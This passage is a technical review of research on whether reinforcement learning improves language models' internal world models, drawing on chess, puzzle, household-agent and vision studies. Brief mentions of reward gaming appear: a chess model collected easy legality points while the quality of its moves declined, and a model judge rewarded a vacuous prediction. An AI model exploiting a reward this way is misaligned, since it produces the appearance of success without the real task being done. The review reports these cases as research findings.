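| 1.5B, then rewarded for correct states | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
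| 7B, fine-tuned | 65.9% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| 7B, then rewarded for correct states | 83.1% | 40.3% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The rewards improved both kinds of prediction, but the smaller model gained 35 points on actions that changed nothing and only 9 on actions that changed something. To predict that an action has no effect, a model needs some knowledge of the rules, but then it only has to copy the old state. The larger model scored slightly higher than GPT-4 overall because it did better on actions with no effect, but it remained clearly worse at predicting changes. In a separate experiment on web pages, rewards raised the score from 49.9% to 65.1% for predicting which items would change. A web agent that used these predictions to choose its actions completed 14.3% of its tasks instead of 12.1%.

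*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains the agent itself to predict the results of its actions before any training on task success, whereas Wu and colleagues trained a separate model to make the predictions. The agent first collects experience by attempting tasks. It then reasons about each action and describes what will happen. A second model converts the description and the real outcome into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The agent receives a reward if the two are similar enough, even if the wording differs.

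The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on τ² Bench, where an agent handles customer service requests. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Rewards for next states | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewards for task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Supervised training on next states, then rewards for task success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
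| Rewards for next states, then for task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Adding the next-state rewards raised scores by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ² Bench compared with task-success training alone. The gains don't seem to come from extra practice with the format. A control model trained on the same data for the same time, but rewarded only for well-formed answers, scored just 2.1 and 0.3 points higher than the untrained model.

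The predictions also got much better. On ALFWorld, people who didn't know which model had made each prediction judged 11% adequate before training and 67% afterwards. On τ² Bench, the figures were 13% and 61%. Still, good predictions can come from knowing what is typical. In one example, the trained agent predicted that a countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop actually held some cutlery, but also sponges, a mug and a spatula. The agent couldn't have known this before looking, so such predictions test its knowledge of kitchens more than its ability to keep track of this one.

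Results also depended heavily on the reward. When a language model judged the predictions instead, it gave full marks to an answer that merely stated that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents.

### How this differs from rewarding success

A reward for task success depends only on how an episode ends. If the town model is rewarded for reaching the depot from the bakery, it can succeed every time by going north and then east, without learning that east and then north also works or where a wrong turn leads. A reward for predicting the next state applies to every action the model tries, including failures, so it covers much more of the map. But the model cannot learn from this reward which places are worth going to, which is presumably why the agent needed both kinds of reward to do best on ALFWorld.

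Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train an agent in a single stage both to succeed at tasks and to predict the observations that follow its actions, with more weight on prediction when the agent is doing badly. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 70.0% to 77.9%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.6% to 80.6%. With a stronger reinforcement learning algorithm, the larger model gained only one percentage point, from 90.8% to 91.8%. It had little room left to improve, so we can't tell whether the agent had already learned most of what it needed from success rewards.

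An agent learns only about the actions it tries, so coverage still matters. But more varied experience isn't necessarily better. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, 43% of the smaller agent's own actions on ALFWorld were invalid. After training on all of this experience, it completed only 2.9% of tasks. Removing most of the easily predicted cases from the training data raised this to 32.6%.

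### Does the improvement carry over?

These gains are good evidence that training can improve a model's knowledge of one environment, but weak evidence that it makes the model more coherent in general. The studies of agents mostly measure correct predictions and completed tasks, and both can improve without the model treating equivalent histories alike. A more direct test would check whether an agent predicts the same kitchen after opening the fridge and picking up a mug in either order.

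What models learn transfers somewhat between similar situations. The simulations in *From Word to World* worked about as well in new room layouts and new types of room, although the model again received a description of each room. Models trained on 1,000 episodes from each of several environments also made better predictions in most of them than models trained on 1,000 episodes from one environment alone, but the jointly trained models saw three to five times as many episodes in total. The exception was StableToolBench, whose tool requests have little in common with household chores or text adventures. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, adding next-state rewards improved ALFWorld performance by 10.9 points on tasks unlike those in training and by 4.6 points on familiar ones.

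The benefits disappear on tasks further from the training environment. The same researchers tested their agents on general knowledge, following instructions, mathematics, science and programming. After training with next-state rewards, no score rose on any of the six tests, and several fell slightly. Supervised training on the same next states reduced performance more, lowering one general knowledge score by 10 points, compared with about 2 points for training with rewards. Training with rewards preserved more of what the models already knew, but there is no sign that learning to predict kitchens or customer service calls improved their understanding of anything else.

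## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Rewards for predicting the next state train a model's knowledge of its world directly. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, such rewards raised the accuracy of an agent's predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. Most reinforcement learning, however, rewards only a correct answer or a completed task, so any change to the world model is a side effect.

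Suppose the town model reaches the depot in 30% of its attempts before reinforcement learning and 90% afterwards. It may now represent its current corner more accurately, so that a probe identifies the corner correctly more often. It may have the same representation but use it better when choosing a turn. Or it may just write "north, east, stop" more often, a route it could already produce.

A better representation would make the world model itself more coherent. Better use of an existing one would make the model's answers more coherent, including on tasks training didn't cover. Writing good routes more often might help only with the routes that earned rewards. The success rate is the same in all three cases, so researchers have to examine activations, edit them, or sample many attempts to tell the cases apart.

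### How GRPO assigns credit

Most of the relevant experiments use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the town model writes eight routes from the bakery to the depot, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each route that gets there and 0 to the others. If two routes succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The score for each successful route is

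(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

and the score for each failed route is

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training raises the probability of every token in the successful routes and lowers that of every token in the failed ones, in proportion to these scores. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point (Kshirsagar, 2026, *The Weight of Silence*).

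If seven of the eight routes succeed, each success scores 0.38 and the single failure scores −2.65. If all eight fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A route the model writes once in 1,000 attempts appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to learning anything really new, because the problems that most need a new approach produce no successful attempts to reinforce.

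This calculation doesn't use the walker's location, so GRPO improves the model's representation of the current corner only if that makes rewarded routes more likely. It can also make the world model less coherent. Suppose both successful routes were "north, east, stop" and one of the failures was "east, north, north, stop". The failed route went wrong only at its third turn, but training also makes the model less likely to go east from the bakery. If this happened often enough, the model would rule out a real street, much as the taxi models trained on shortest paths ruled out legal turns.

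### Models that can't follow the game

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used GRPO to train three general-purpose models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. Each prompt gave the board in FEN, a standard text notation for chess positions, and listed the legal moves. Rewarding only the best move failed completely for two of the models. Rewarding each move according to the winning chances a separate chess network gave it generally worked better, but all the models stopped improving at about 25% to 30% of puzzles solved. Chess models with a rating of 1800, typical of a strong club player, solve 66.5%. Fine-tuning the models beforehand on 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 did not raise this limit.

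To find out why, Hwang and colleagues gave the starting models a position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. The base and instruction-tuned versions of all three models scored 0.0%. When the models had to pick the better of two moves, none scored above 53.7% (guessing would give 50%). They suspect that reinforcement learning can't make up for chess knowledge missing from pretraining.

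The 0.0% may understate how well the models track the pieces, because a FEN string also records castling rights and move counts, and an error in either makes the whole string wrong. Probes have recovered some features of chess positions from off-the-shelf Qwen models, so these models may represent more of the board than they can write down. The researchers ran the FEN test only on the models before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether training improved their ability to update a position. These are also small models from 2024, and their limits may not apply to the leading reasoning models that other researchers have since tested at chess.

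Kshirsagar found a similar limit on the quality of chess moves. He trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do part of its reasoning by feeding its activations back in as input instead of writing words. Reinforcement learning then raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61% and eliminated false claims of checkmate, but the model did not get better at finding the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranks best.

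A model that makes more legal moves may represent the board more accurately, or it may just choose moves that are usually legal more often. When Kshirsagar replaced the model's silent steps with random noise of the same strength, performance stayed the same, both before and after reinforcement learning. The gain therefore doesn't depend on what the model computes in those steps and must lie mainly in the parameters.

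The choice of reward also mattered. In an earlier version of the training, which used written reasoning, Kshirsagar gave separate points for a move's legality and its quality. The model learned to earn the easy points for legality while the quality of its moves fell. He then gave every illegal move the minimum score and graded only legal moves on quality, so legality could no longer make up for poor play.

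### How pretraining shapes the gains

Hwang and colleagues could not control how much chess their models had seen in pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training chess models from scratch. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained them with GRPO on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

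The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues summarize this in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, and L is the model's error at predicting unseen human games. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the number of computing operations used for reinforcement learning. The first term gives R when C is 10²⁰, and the second gives the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C. When C was 10²⁰, ranking the models by L gave almost the same order as ranking them by R (the correlation had an absolute value of 0.99).

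Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of T. Larger models improved slightly faster than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens. Both trends flatten on puzzles a model can already solve. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Scaling up pretraining therefore seems to make each reward in reinforcement learning more useful.

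Reinforcement learning had different effects on single and repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, its pass@1 on that problem is 5%, but its pass@64 is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

In the chess models, pass@1 rose substantially with reinforcement learning. Pass@16 also rose for a 20-million-parameter model, but for larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same computation for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more.

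To explain the difference, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes moved a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that was already the model's top choice. Reinforcement learning thus made some puzzles easier to solve and others harder, which is why pass@16 barely changed.

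A model that gives a move a 4% probability will try it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the model will solve it only about once in 16,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of each move to 50%, the model will solve the puzzle once in eight attempts on average. Training can therefore make a puzzle solvable in practice without teaching the model any move it would never have tried.

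The researchers also examined the written reasoning of two models, with 20 million and 50 million parameters. After reinforcement learning, both considered more alternatives and proposed better moves for each side, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. This may be because their representation of the board became less reliable with each imagined move, because the fine-tuning examples were shallow, or because wider search earned rewards more easily. Shen and colleagues based their conclusions on the moves and did not probe the models for a representation of the board, so their results show that move choice improved but can't show whether that representation did.

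### Better cubes before reinforcement learning

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve two sizes of Rubik's cube and used probes to examine them. Each model received only the starting colors of a scrambled cube and had to write the moves that solve it, so it had to keep track of each square's color as it went.

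Some models learned only to predict the moves of a cube's shortest solution. Others first learned to predict the colors of all the squares after random moves, or learned to predict colors and solution moves at the same time. Both ways of training on colors made it easier to read the cube's state from the activations with linear probes. Causal interventions also worked better on these models. When the researchers replaced the represented cube with another, the models more often chose a good move for the new cube.

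The researchers then split their training data in half. They trained on the first half and used the second either for more fine-tuning or for GRPO. The table shows the share of 3×3×3 cubes solved within three moves of the shortest solution:

| | First half only | Second half for fine-tuning | Second half for GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Colors first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
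| Colors and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

GRPO added about 2 percentage points to the models trained only on moves and about 4 to the others. Most of the difference between the rows existed before GRPO began.

For a closer look, Gupta and colleagues trained 41 models of each cube size with the same fine-tuning and GRPO but different amounts of practice at predicting colors. They then compared probe accuracy before GRPO with the gain from GRPO:

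| | 2×2×2 | 3×3×3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all 41 models | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Correlation, without the seven lowest probe scores | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Average gain, second-lowest of six groups by probe accuracy | 9.4 points | 4.7 points |
| Average gain, highest group | 23.9 points | 6.0 points |

The weakest models distort the trend for different reasons in the two cubes. On the small cube, some of them solved almost nothing before GRPO, so it had little success to reinforce. On the large cube, they gained 5.6 points, more than some better models, apparently because they had more room to improve. These are reasonable grounds for leaving them out, but the researchers chose to do so after seeing the results. Without them, the correlation for the large cube is strong, but it reflects a difference of little more than one percentage point in the average gain. The effect on the small cube is much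 larger.

The correlation also doesn't prove that the better representation caused the larger gain. Models with more practice at predicting colors were already better at solving cubes before GRPO, so they would have produced more successful attempts to learn from. But the interventions showed that these models also relied more on the representation, which makes it plausible that it helped.

Gupta and colleagues show how a good representation affects reinforcement learning. They do not report probe accuracy after GRPO, so it is unclear whether GRPO improved the model's representation of the cube, damaged it or left it unchanged while raising the success rate. Even after GRPO, only 8% to 19% of the models' solutions on the small cube were as short as possible, depending on the earlier training.

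### Probing a model throughout training

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* probes three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters before and after GRPO training on tic-tac-toe. The untrained models chose the best move 0.4% to 8% of the time when forced to answer in the required format, while the trained ones did so 27% to 76% of the time.

In the best of these models, GRPO changed none of the probes' scores by more than 0.005. Before GRPO, the probes already identified perfectly whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed, and whether the position was legal. They did worse on concepts such as whether the player had to block or could force a win, scoring between 0.68 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. In a middle layer, however, GRPO made the stage of the game much more prominent and the player's turn much less so.

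The researchers conclude that the models learned to rely more on facts stated in the prompt. Their causal tests only partly support this. They took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. Copying in a late layer made the model choose the best move for the board the activations came from in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying. Copying in three middle layers had no effect. The board information that determines the move is therefore in the late layers, and the change in the middle layer may have had little to do with the better play.

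The trained models also showed signs of incoherence. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on that set of boards. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because several moves can be equally good. But the best model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. A model that formed the same representation of the board from both formats would not have lost so much accuracy.

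Each prompt gave the complete board, so these models never had to infer the position from a list of moves. The probes also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. The results are good evidence that GRPO can improve play without improving the representation of these concepts, but weak evidence about state tracking.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* that probe accuracy can rise. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to act in four environments: FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes; Sokoban, where it pushes a box onto a target and may be unable to undo a bad push; a card game based on arithmetic; and a search for objects in simulated rooms.

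At eleven points in training, the researchers froze the model and trained probes to answer a question about an image. In FrozenLake, the probes had to count the holes, and in Sokoban they had to count the boxes. The researchers probed the vision encoder, which turns images into activations, and two layers of the language model that receives them:

| | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, before → after | 15.6% → 78.1% | 13.5% → 80.4% |
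| Probe of the vision encoder, range during training | 65.6–68.9% | 20.7–23.6% |
| Probe of a middle layer, before → after | 80.6% → 91.7% | 47.9% → 63.6% |
| Probe of the last layer, before → after | 80.6% → 85.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |

The vision encoder provided about as much information as before, but the language model's layers represented more of it in a readable form. Most of this improvement came in the first three of the ten intervals between tests. The model also got up to 11 percentage points better at answering questions about the images. Supervised fine-tuning on expert examples produced no such improvement.

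Zhang and colleagues attribute some of this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. During training, the later layers came to give slightly more weight to the image. To test whether this mattered, they increased that weight in the untrained model. Its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on FrozenLake questions and from 25.0% to 27.9% on Sokoban questions. When they increased the weight of the text instead, accuracy fell on both.

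These effects are small and were measured on small test sets. The published Sokoban percentages are all consistent with a test set of 140 images. If that is the size, the intervention fixed four more answers and the middle-layer probe got 22 more right. The probe's gain is much larger and agrees with the FrozenLake result, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A second vision-language model showed the same pattern in FrozenLake.

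The findings support both better use of existing information and a better representation. The language model made more use of the image, and as a result its own layers contained a more accurate count. But the number of boxes is only a small part of the state in Sokoban, which also includes the positions of the boxes, walls, targets and player. A model could count the boxes perfectly and still lose track of where they are after a push. The tests also used single images, not positions reached by a series of actions.

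The model also left much of the information unused. Before training, a probe on the middle layer counted FrozenLake's holes correctly 80.6% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. An 11-point improvement would raise the model's accuracy to about 40%, still far below the probe's. Some of the gap may exist because the researchers trained the probe specifically to count holes but rewarded the model only for crossing the grid.

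### How much of the gain is formatting?

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more deflationary conclusion. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to solve mathematics problems, mainly with GRPO. They tracked changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, in this case 32 out of 12,288. They trained one dictionary on activations from the starting model and all later versions, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

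Most of the change in the layer examined, near the end of the network, involved about ten features. The features that became stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Features for the objects and units in the problems became weaker.

The researchers then steered the starting model, which means they added the strengthened features to its activations while it worked, leaving its parameters unchanged. They state that this recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, but do not show how they calculated that figure. Their detailed results are more informative:

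| | Starting model | Starting model with steering | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Used the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Steering raised the score used as the training reward by more than reinforcement learning did. But the starting model often found the right answer and failed to put it between the required tags, which counted as an error. Ignoring format, reinforcement learning added only 3.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The experiment shows that steering can reproduce a gain in formatting, but this training run improved reasoning too little to show whether steering can reproduce 80% of such an improvement.

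Another 2,000 steps of training did more, raising the share of answers that were correct in any format from about 30% to 41%. The researchers also identified a small group of features whose removal made the trained model worse at arithmetic but barely affected its general knowledge. Adding these features to the starting model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 percentage points of improvement. The features stayed active as the trained model worked through a problem but faded in the starting model. These results look more like better use of an existing ability than a change in formatting, although the ability is arithmetic, not state tracking.

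The dictionary may also have missed important changes. It left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that half could include information about a problem's state. The researchers built the dictionary from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. They also describe a synthetic test for detecting entirely new features, but report no results from it.

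Other comparisons also found that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's features in place. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that it added few new features and largely preserved the old ones, while supervised fine-tuning added many and removed others. A few new features can still matter a great deal, and old features can work together in new ways. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that models solving mathematics problems generally had stronger signals, spread across more internal pathways, after training with GRPO or a similar algorithm. The study does not identify what those signals represent. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a result closer to state tracking, in which fine-tuning strengthened the model's existing mechanism for tracking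 entities in a text, but that training was not specifically reinforcement learning.

### Solving new problems or solving old ones more often

If reinforcement learning only makes good outputs more frequent, the starting model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts per problem, but their starting models matched or overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues took this to mean that training mostly favors reasoning the starting model could already produce, and can even narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

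Du and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. They took 29 school mathematics problems that a starting model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the starting model solved an average of 23.5% of them per attempt, and solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. In another comparison, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a starting model's score on one set of problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On a harder set, the examples closed only about a third of the gap.

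Critics object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, because a model with enough attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, especially when the answer is a small whole number. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore count an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends the range of problems that models can solve in mathematics and programming. They argue that rewards for the final answer alone can encourage sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more reliably.

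Longer training and different tasks may also change the result. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes two 2025 studies in which models learned to do things that their starting versions failed to do even in many attempts. One used prolonged reinforcement learning, and the other used tasks that combine simpler skills. Such results are hard to interpret in a general-purpose model, because the new behavior may have been in its pretraining data, or the starting version may already have been able to produce it, but only very rarely.

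*Select and Improve* (2026) found that, in mathematics, models gained most from choosing better among strategies already in the pretraining data, and that no new strategies appeared. Models also got better at carrying out a strategy, but only when the reinforcement learning problems were harder than the fine-tuning problems. The disagreement therefore seems to come partly from differences in training conditions. Short training on familiar problems mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, while long training on suitably difficult problems is more likely to produce new combinations.

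Pass@k is a poor guide to coherence because it gives full credit for one success among many failures. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about a map correctly 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, and reinforcement learning raises this to 99%. Its pass@16 was already almost 100%, so that score barely changes, even though its answers now contradict one another much less often. A model like the taxi model trained on random walks, which has a good map but often loses track of its location, mainly lacks this kind of reliability.

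The best-supported effect of reinforcement learning is that it makes good outputs more frequent, since this alone can explain most of the gains in small models after short training. Decent evidence, particularly from the vision-language experiments, also suggests that it helps models use information they already have. The evidence that it improves state representations comes mainly from those same experiments, whose probes tested only for isolated facts about single images.

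None of these studies tested whether a model became better at treating two routes to the same state alike. The taxi model would be a good one to test. Researchers could train it with rewards for reaching its destination and compare its compression score and how often it loses track of its position before and after training. A higher compression score with the same map would indicate that the model uses its map better. If probes could also recover streets that they couldn't before, that would indicate a better representation.

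## What written reasoning adds: evidence from chess and unfamiliar games

A reasoning model can write down the state of a situation, update the text after each event, and read it back when needed, rather than keeping the whole situation in its activations. Its answers may then be consistent with a single world even if it would have represented that world badly when answering immediately. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from chess.

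### Writing the board down

Suppose a game begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bb5. Each move names the square where a piece lands, with N for a knight, B for a bishop and no letter for a pawn. The order 1. Nf3 d6 2. e4 e5 3. Bb5 leads to the same position. Black's pawn has left d7, so White's bishop on b5 checks the black king on e8 along the open diagonal. Black has only six legal replies, of which five block the bishop and one moves the king.

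A model that has to answer at once might move a knight to f6, one of the most common moves in chess but illegal here because it leaves the king in check. If the model made this mistake after one move order but not the other, it would fail the compression test. A reasoning model can first write "White bishop on b5, Black king on e8, c6 and d7 empty, so Black is in check". If it writes this after both move orders and chooses its move from what it has written, it will treat them alike.

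Writing out the board doesn't change how the model represents the position when it first reads the moves. But a written board, unlike the one represented inside Othello-GPT, is available to every layer when the model computes its next step.

The method works only if the model updates the text correctly. If each update is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the board is right after n updates with probability pⁿ. After 47 updates, the board is right 62% of the time if each update is 99% accurate, and 95% of the time if each is 99.9% accurate. The model also has to use what it wrote, even though the original list of moves is still in its input and may lead it to a different answer.

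### Boards that no game would produce

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared the same model with more and less reasoning on 1,500 positions, 500 of each of three kinds. The first kind consists of openings that each occur in at least 1,000 master games. The researchers created the second kind by playing ten random moves for each side and discarding any position found in the database of master games. They created the third by placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The rules of chess are the same for all three kinds, so a model that applied the rules coherently should rarely make an illegal move in any position.

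Each prompt gave the board in FEN notation and asked for the best move. The table shows how often the move was illegal and, for legal moves, how much they worsened the position according to the chess engine Stockfish:

| | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves: GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
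| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Average loss from legal moves, in pawns: GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 3.94 | 7.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 3.25 | 5.35 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.26 | 2.92 | 5.37 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.09 | 0.70 | 1.86 |

On the scattered boards, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made only slightly fewer illegal moves than GPT-4o, but when GPT-5 reasoned more, it made about four fifths fewer. Without much reasoning, none of the GPT models chose better moves on these boards than a program that picked legal moves at random.

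Two newer models showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings and 51.6% of the scattered positions, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2% and 72.0%. Claude's 72.0% is partly an artifact of the 1,024-token limit on replies. In 40% of the scattered positions, it began to reason in its answer, contrary to the instructions, and was cut off. Excluding those replies, its rate was 54.3%.

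Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, but their two arguments for this are weak. The first is that moderate reasoning reduced the average loss (counting an illegal move as a loss of ten pawns) by 77% in the openings but only 65% on the scattered boards. However, the largest relative reduction, 85%, came in the positions after random moves, which the database didn't contain. The second is that each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by a smaller percentage on the scattered boards. That percentage was bound to look small, because GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens for each scattered board, compared with 3,400 for an opening, and no loss can fall by more than 100%.

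Nearly all of GPT-5's remaining illegal moves in the scattered positions also involved threats to the king. With moderate reasoning, it made an illegal move in 21.9% of the scattered positions with a check and in only 0.9% of those without one, so it could apply the ordinary rules of movement to a bizarre board almost perfectly. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions, but in only 0.4% of the openings. A player in check also usually has few legal moves, so one oversight is more likely to produce an illegal move than it would be elsewhere.

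Checks don't fully explain the increase in illegal moves. When the player was not in check, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on the scattered boards. Pleiss and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which both novice and expert players made errors less than 1% of the time when looking for checks, even with unfamiliar symbols for the pieces. Nobody has tested people on the scattered boards, but the experiment suggests that unfamiliarity should slow people down without making them less able to follow the rules.

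### Which chess tasks reasoning improves

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 models on 3,500 questions, ranging from the rules of chess to expert commentary. Among models tested with reasoning both on and off, turning it on raised the average score by 14.7 percentage points. Of the models the paper singles out, GPT-5 gained the most, rising from 44.0% to 79.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 41.7% to 51.8%. The lower scores still reflect some reasoning, since GPT-5 wrote about 1,200 tokens per question with reasoning off, compared with about 9,100 with it on.

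Even after these gains, some kinds of question were much easier than others. With reasoning, GPT-5 got 97% of the structural questions right. These ask which piece is on a square, which moves are legal, or what the complete board looks like after up to 15 moves. Three of the 11 structural tasks require updating a board. If the tasks are equally large, GPT-5 must have answered nearly nine in ten of the updating questions correctly, even if all its structural errors were on those questions. The smaller models that Hwang and colleagues tried to teach chess with reinforcement learning could not write out the board after even one move.

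GPT-5 did much worse when it had to judge who was winning and by how much. It picked the right answer from five options 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A person can know where every piece stands and still misjudge the position, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5's picture of the board is incoherent. But Wen and colleagues also found contradictions among GPT-5's errors. It sometimes reasoned about pieces that weren't there, or worked out the right idea and then gave a different move.

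They then added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts, and scores rose clearly. The list added no information, since the FEN string already specifies the whole board. But FEN compresses rows of empty squares into numbers, so a model has to decode it before it can reason about the position. Some of the errors must therefore have come from misreading the board, and written reasoning can't fix those if the model starts by writing down the wrong board.

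### Playing from a list of moves

Chess players sometimes play blindfolded, hearing only the moves. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, gave models the same task. In one setting, the prompt showed the current board. In the other, it contained only the conversation so far, in which the two players had exchanged their moves, with an average of 47 turns. The models had to choose a legal move in 1,000 positions without a list of the options:

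| Share of moves that were legal | Board shown | Moves only |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% |

The first four are reasoning models, and all of them did worse without the board. The other three, which are not reasoning models or ran without long reasoning, did slightly or clearly better without the board. Liu and colleagues read the replies and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the board in writing and had great difficulty, especially in conversations of more than 90 turns. The reasoning models' illegal moves came after longer conversations than their legal ones, while conversation length made little difference for the other models.

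DeepSeek-R1 struggled even though it knew the rules. On 200 test boards, it always identified the piece on a given square, and it listed that piece's legal moves almost perfectly. It seems to have failed at keeping track of the steps, where one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Some replies may also have reached the 16,384-token limit before they were finished.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 mostly continued from the last move without reconstructing the board. This produced more legal moves than DeepSeek-R1's careful method, which is some evidence for implicit world models. Chess games in training data are mostly lists of moves, so models have had far more practice continuing such a list than maintaining a written board. But the moves weren't necessarily good. GPT-4.1 found one of Stockfish's top three moves 29.3% of the time with the board and 20.2% without it.

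Claude 3.7 Sonnet also seemed to reconstruct the board, but it used few tokens. And o3 still made legal moves 86.9% of the time, so writing down the board state can work if a model does it accurately enough. All of these models are now old.

### Whole games and second chances

Newer models make illegal moves far less often. In *Game Arena* (2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues had each pair of 11 models play 40 games of chess. On each turn, a model received the current board and all the moves played so far, but not a list of legal moves. If it gave an illegal or unreadable move, it could try again up to three times before losing the game.

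The ratings below use the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 above an opponent should score about 91% of the points in their games. The weakest model is set to zero, so the ratings are not comparable with human ones.

| | Rating | Retries per game |
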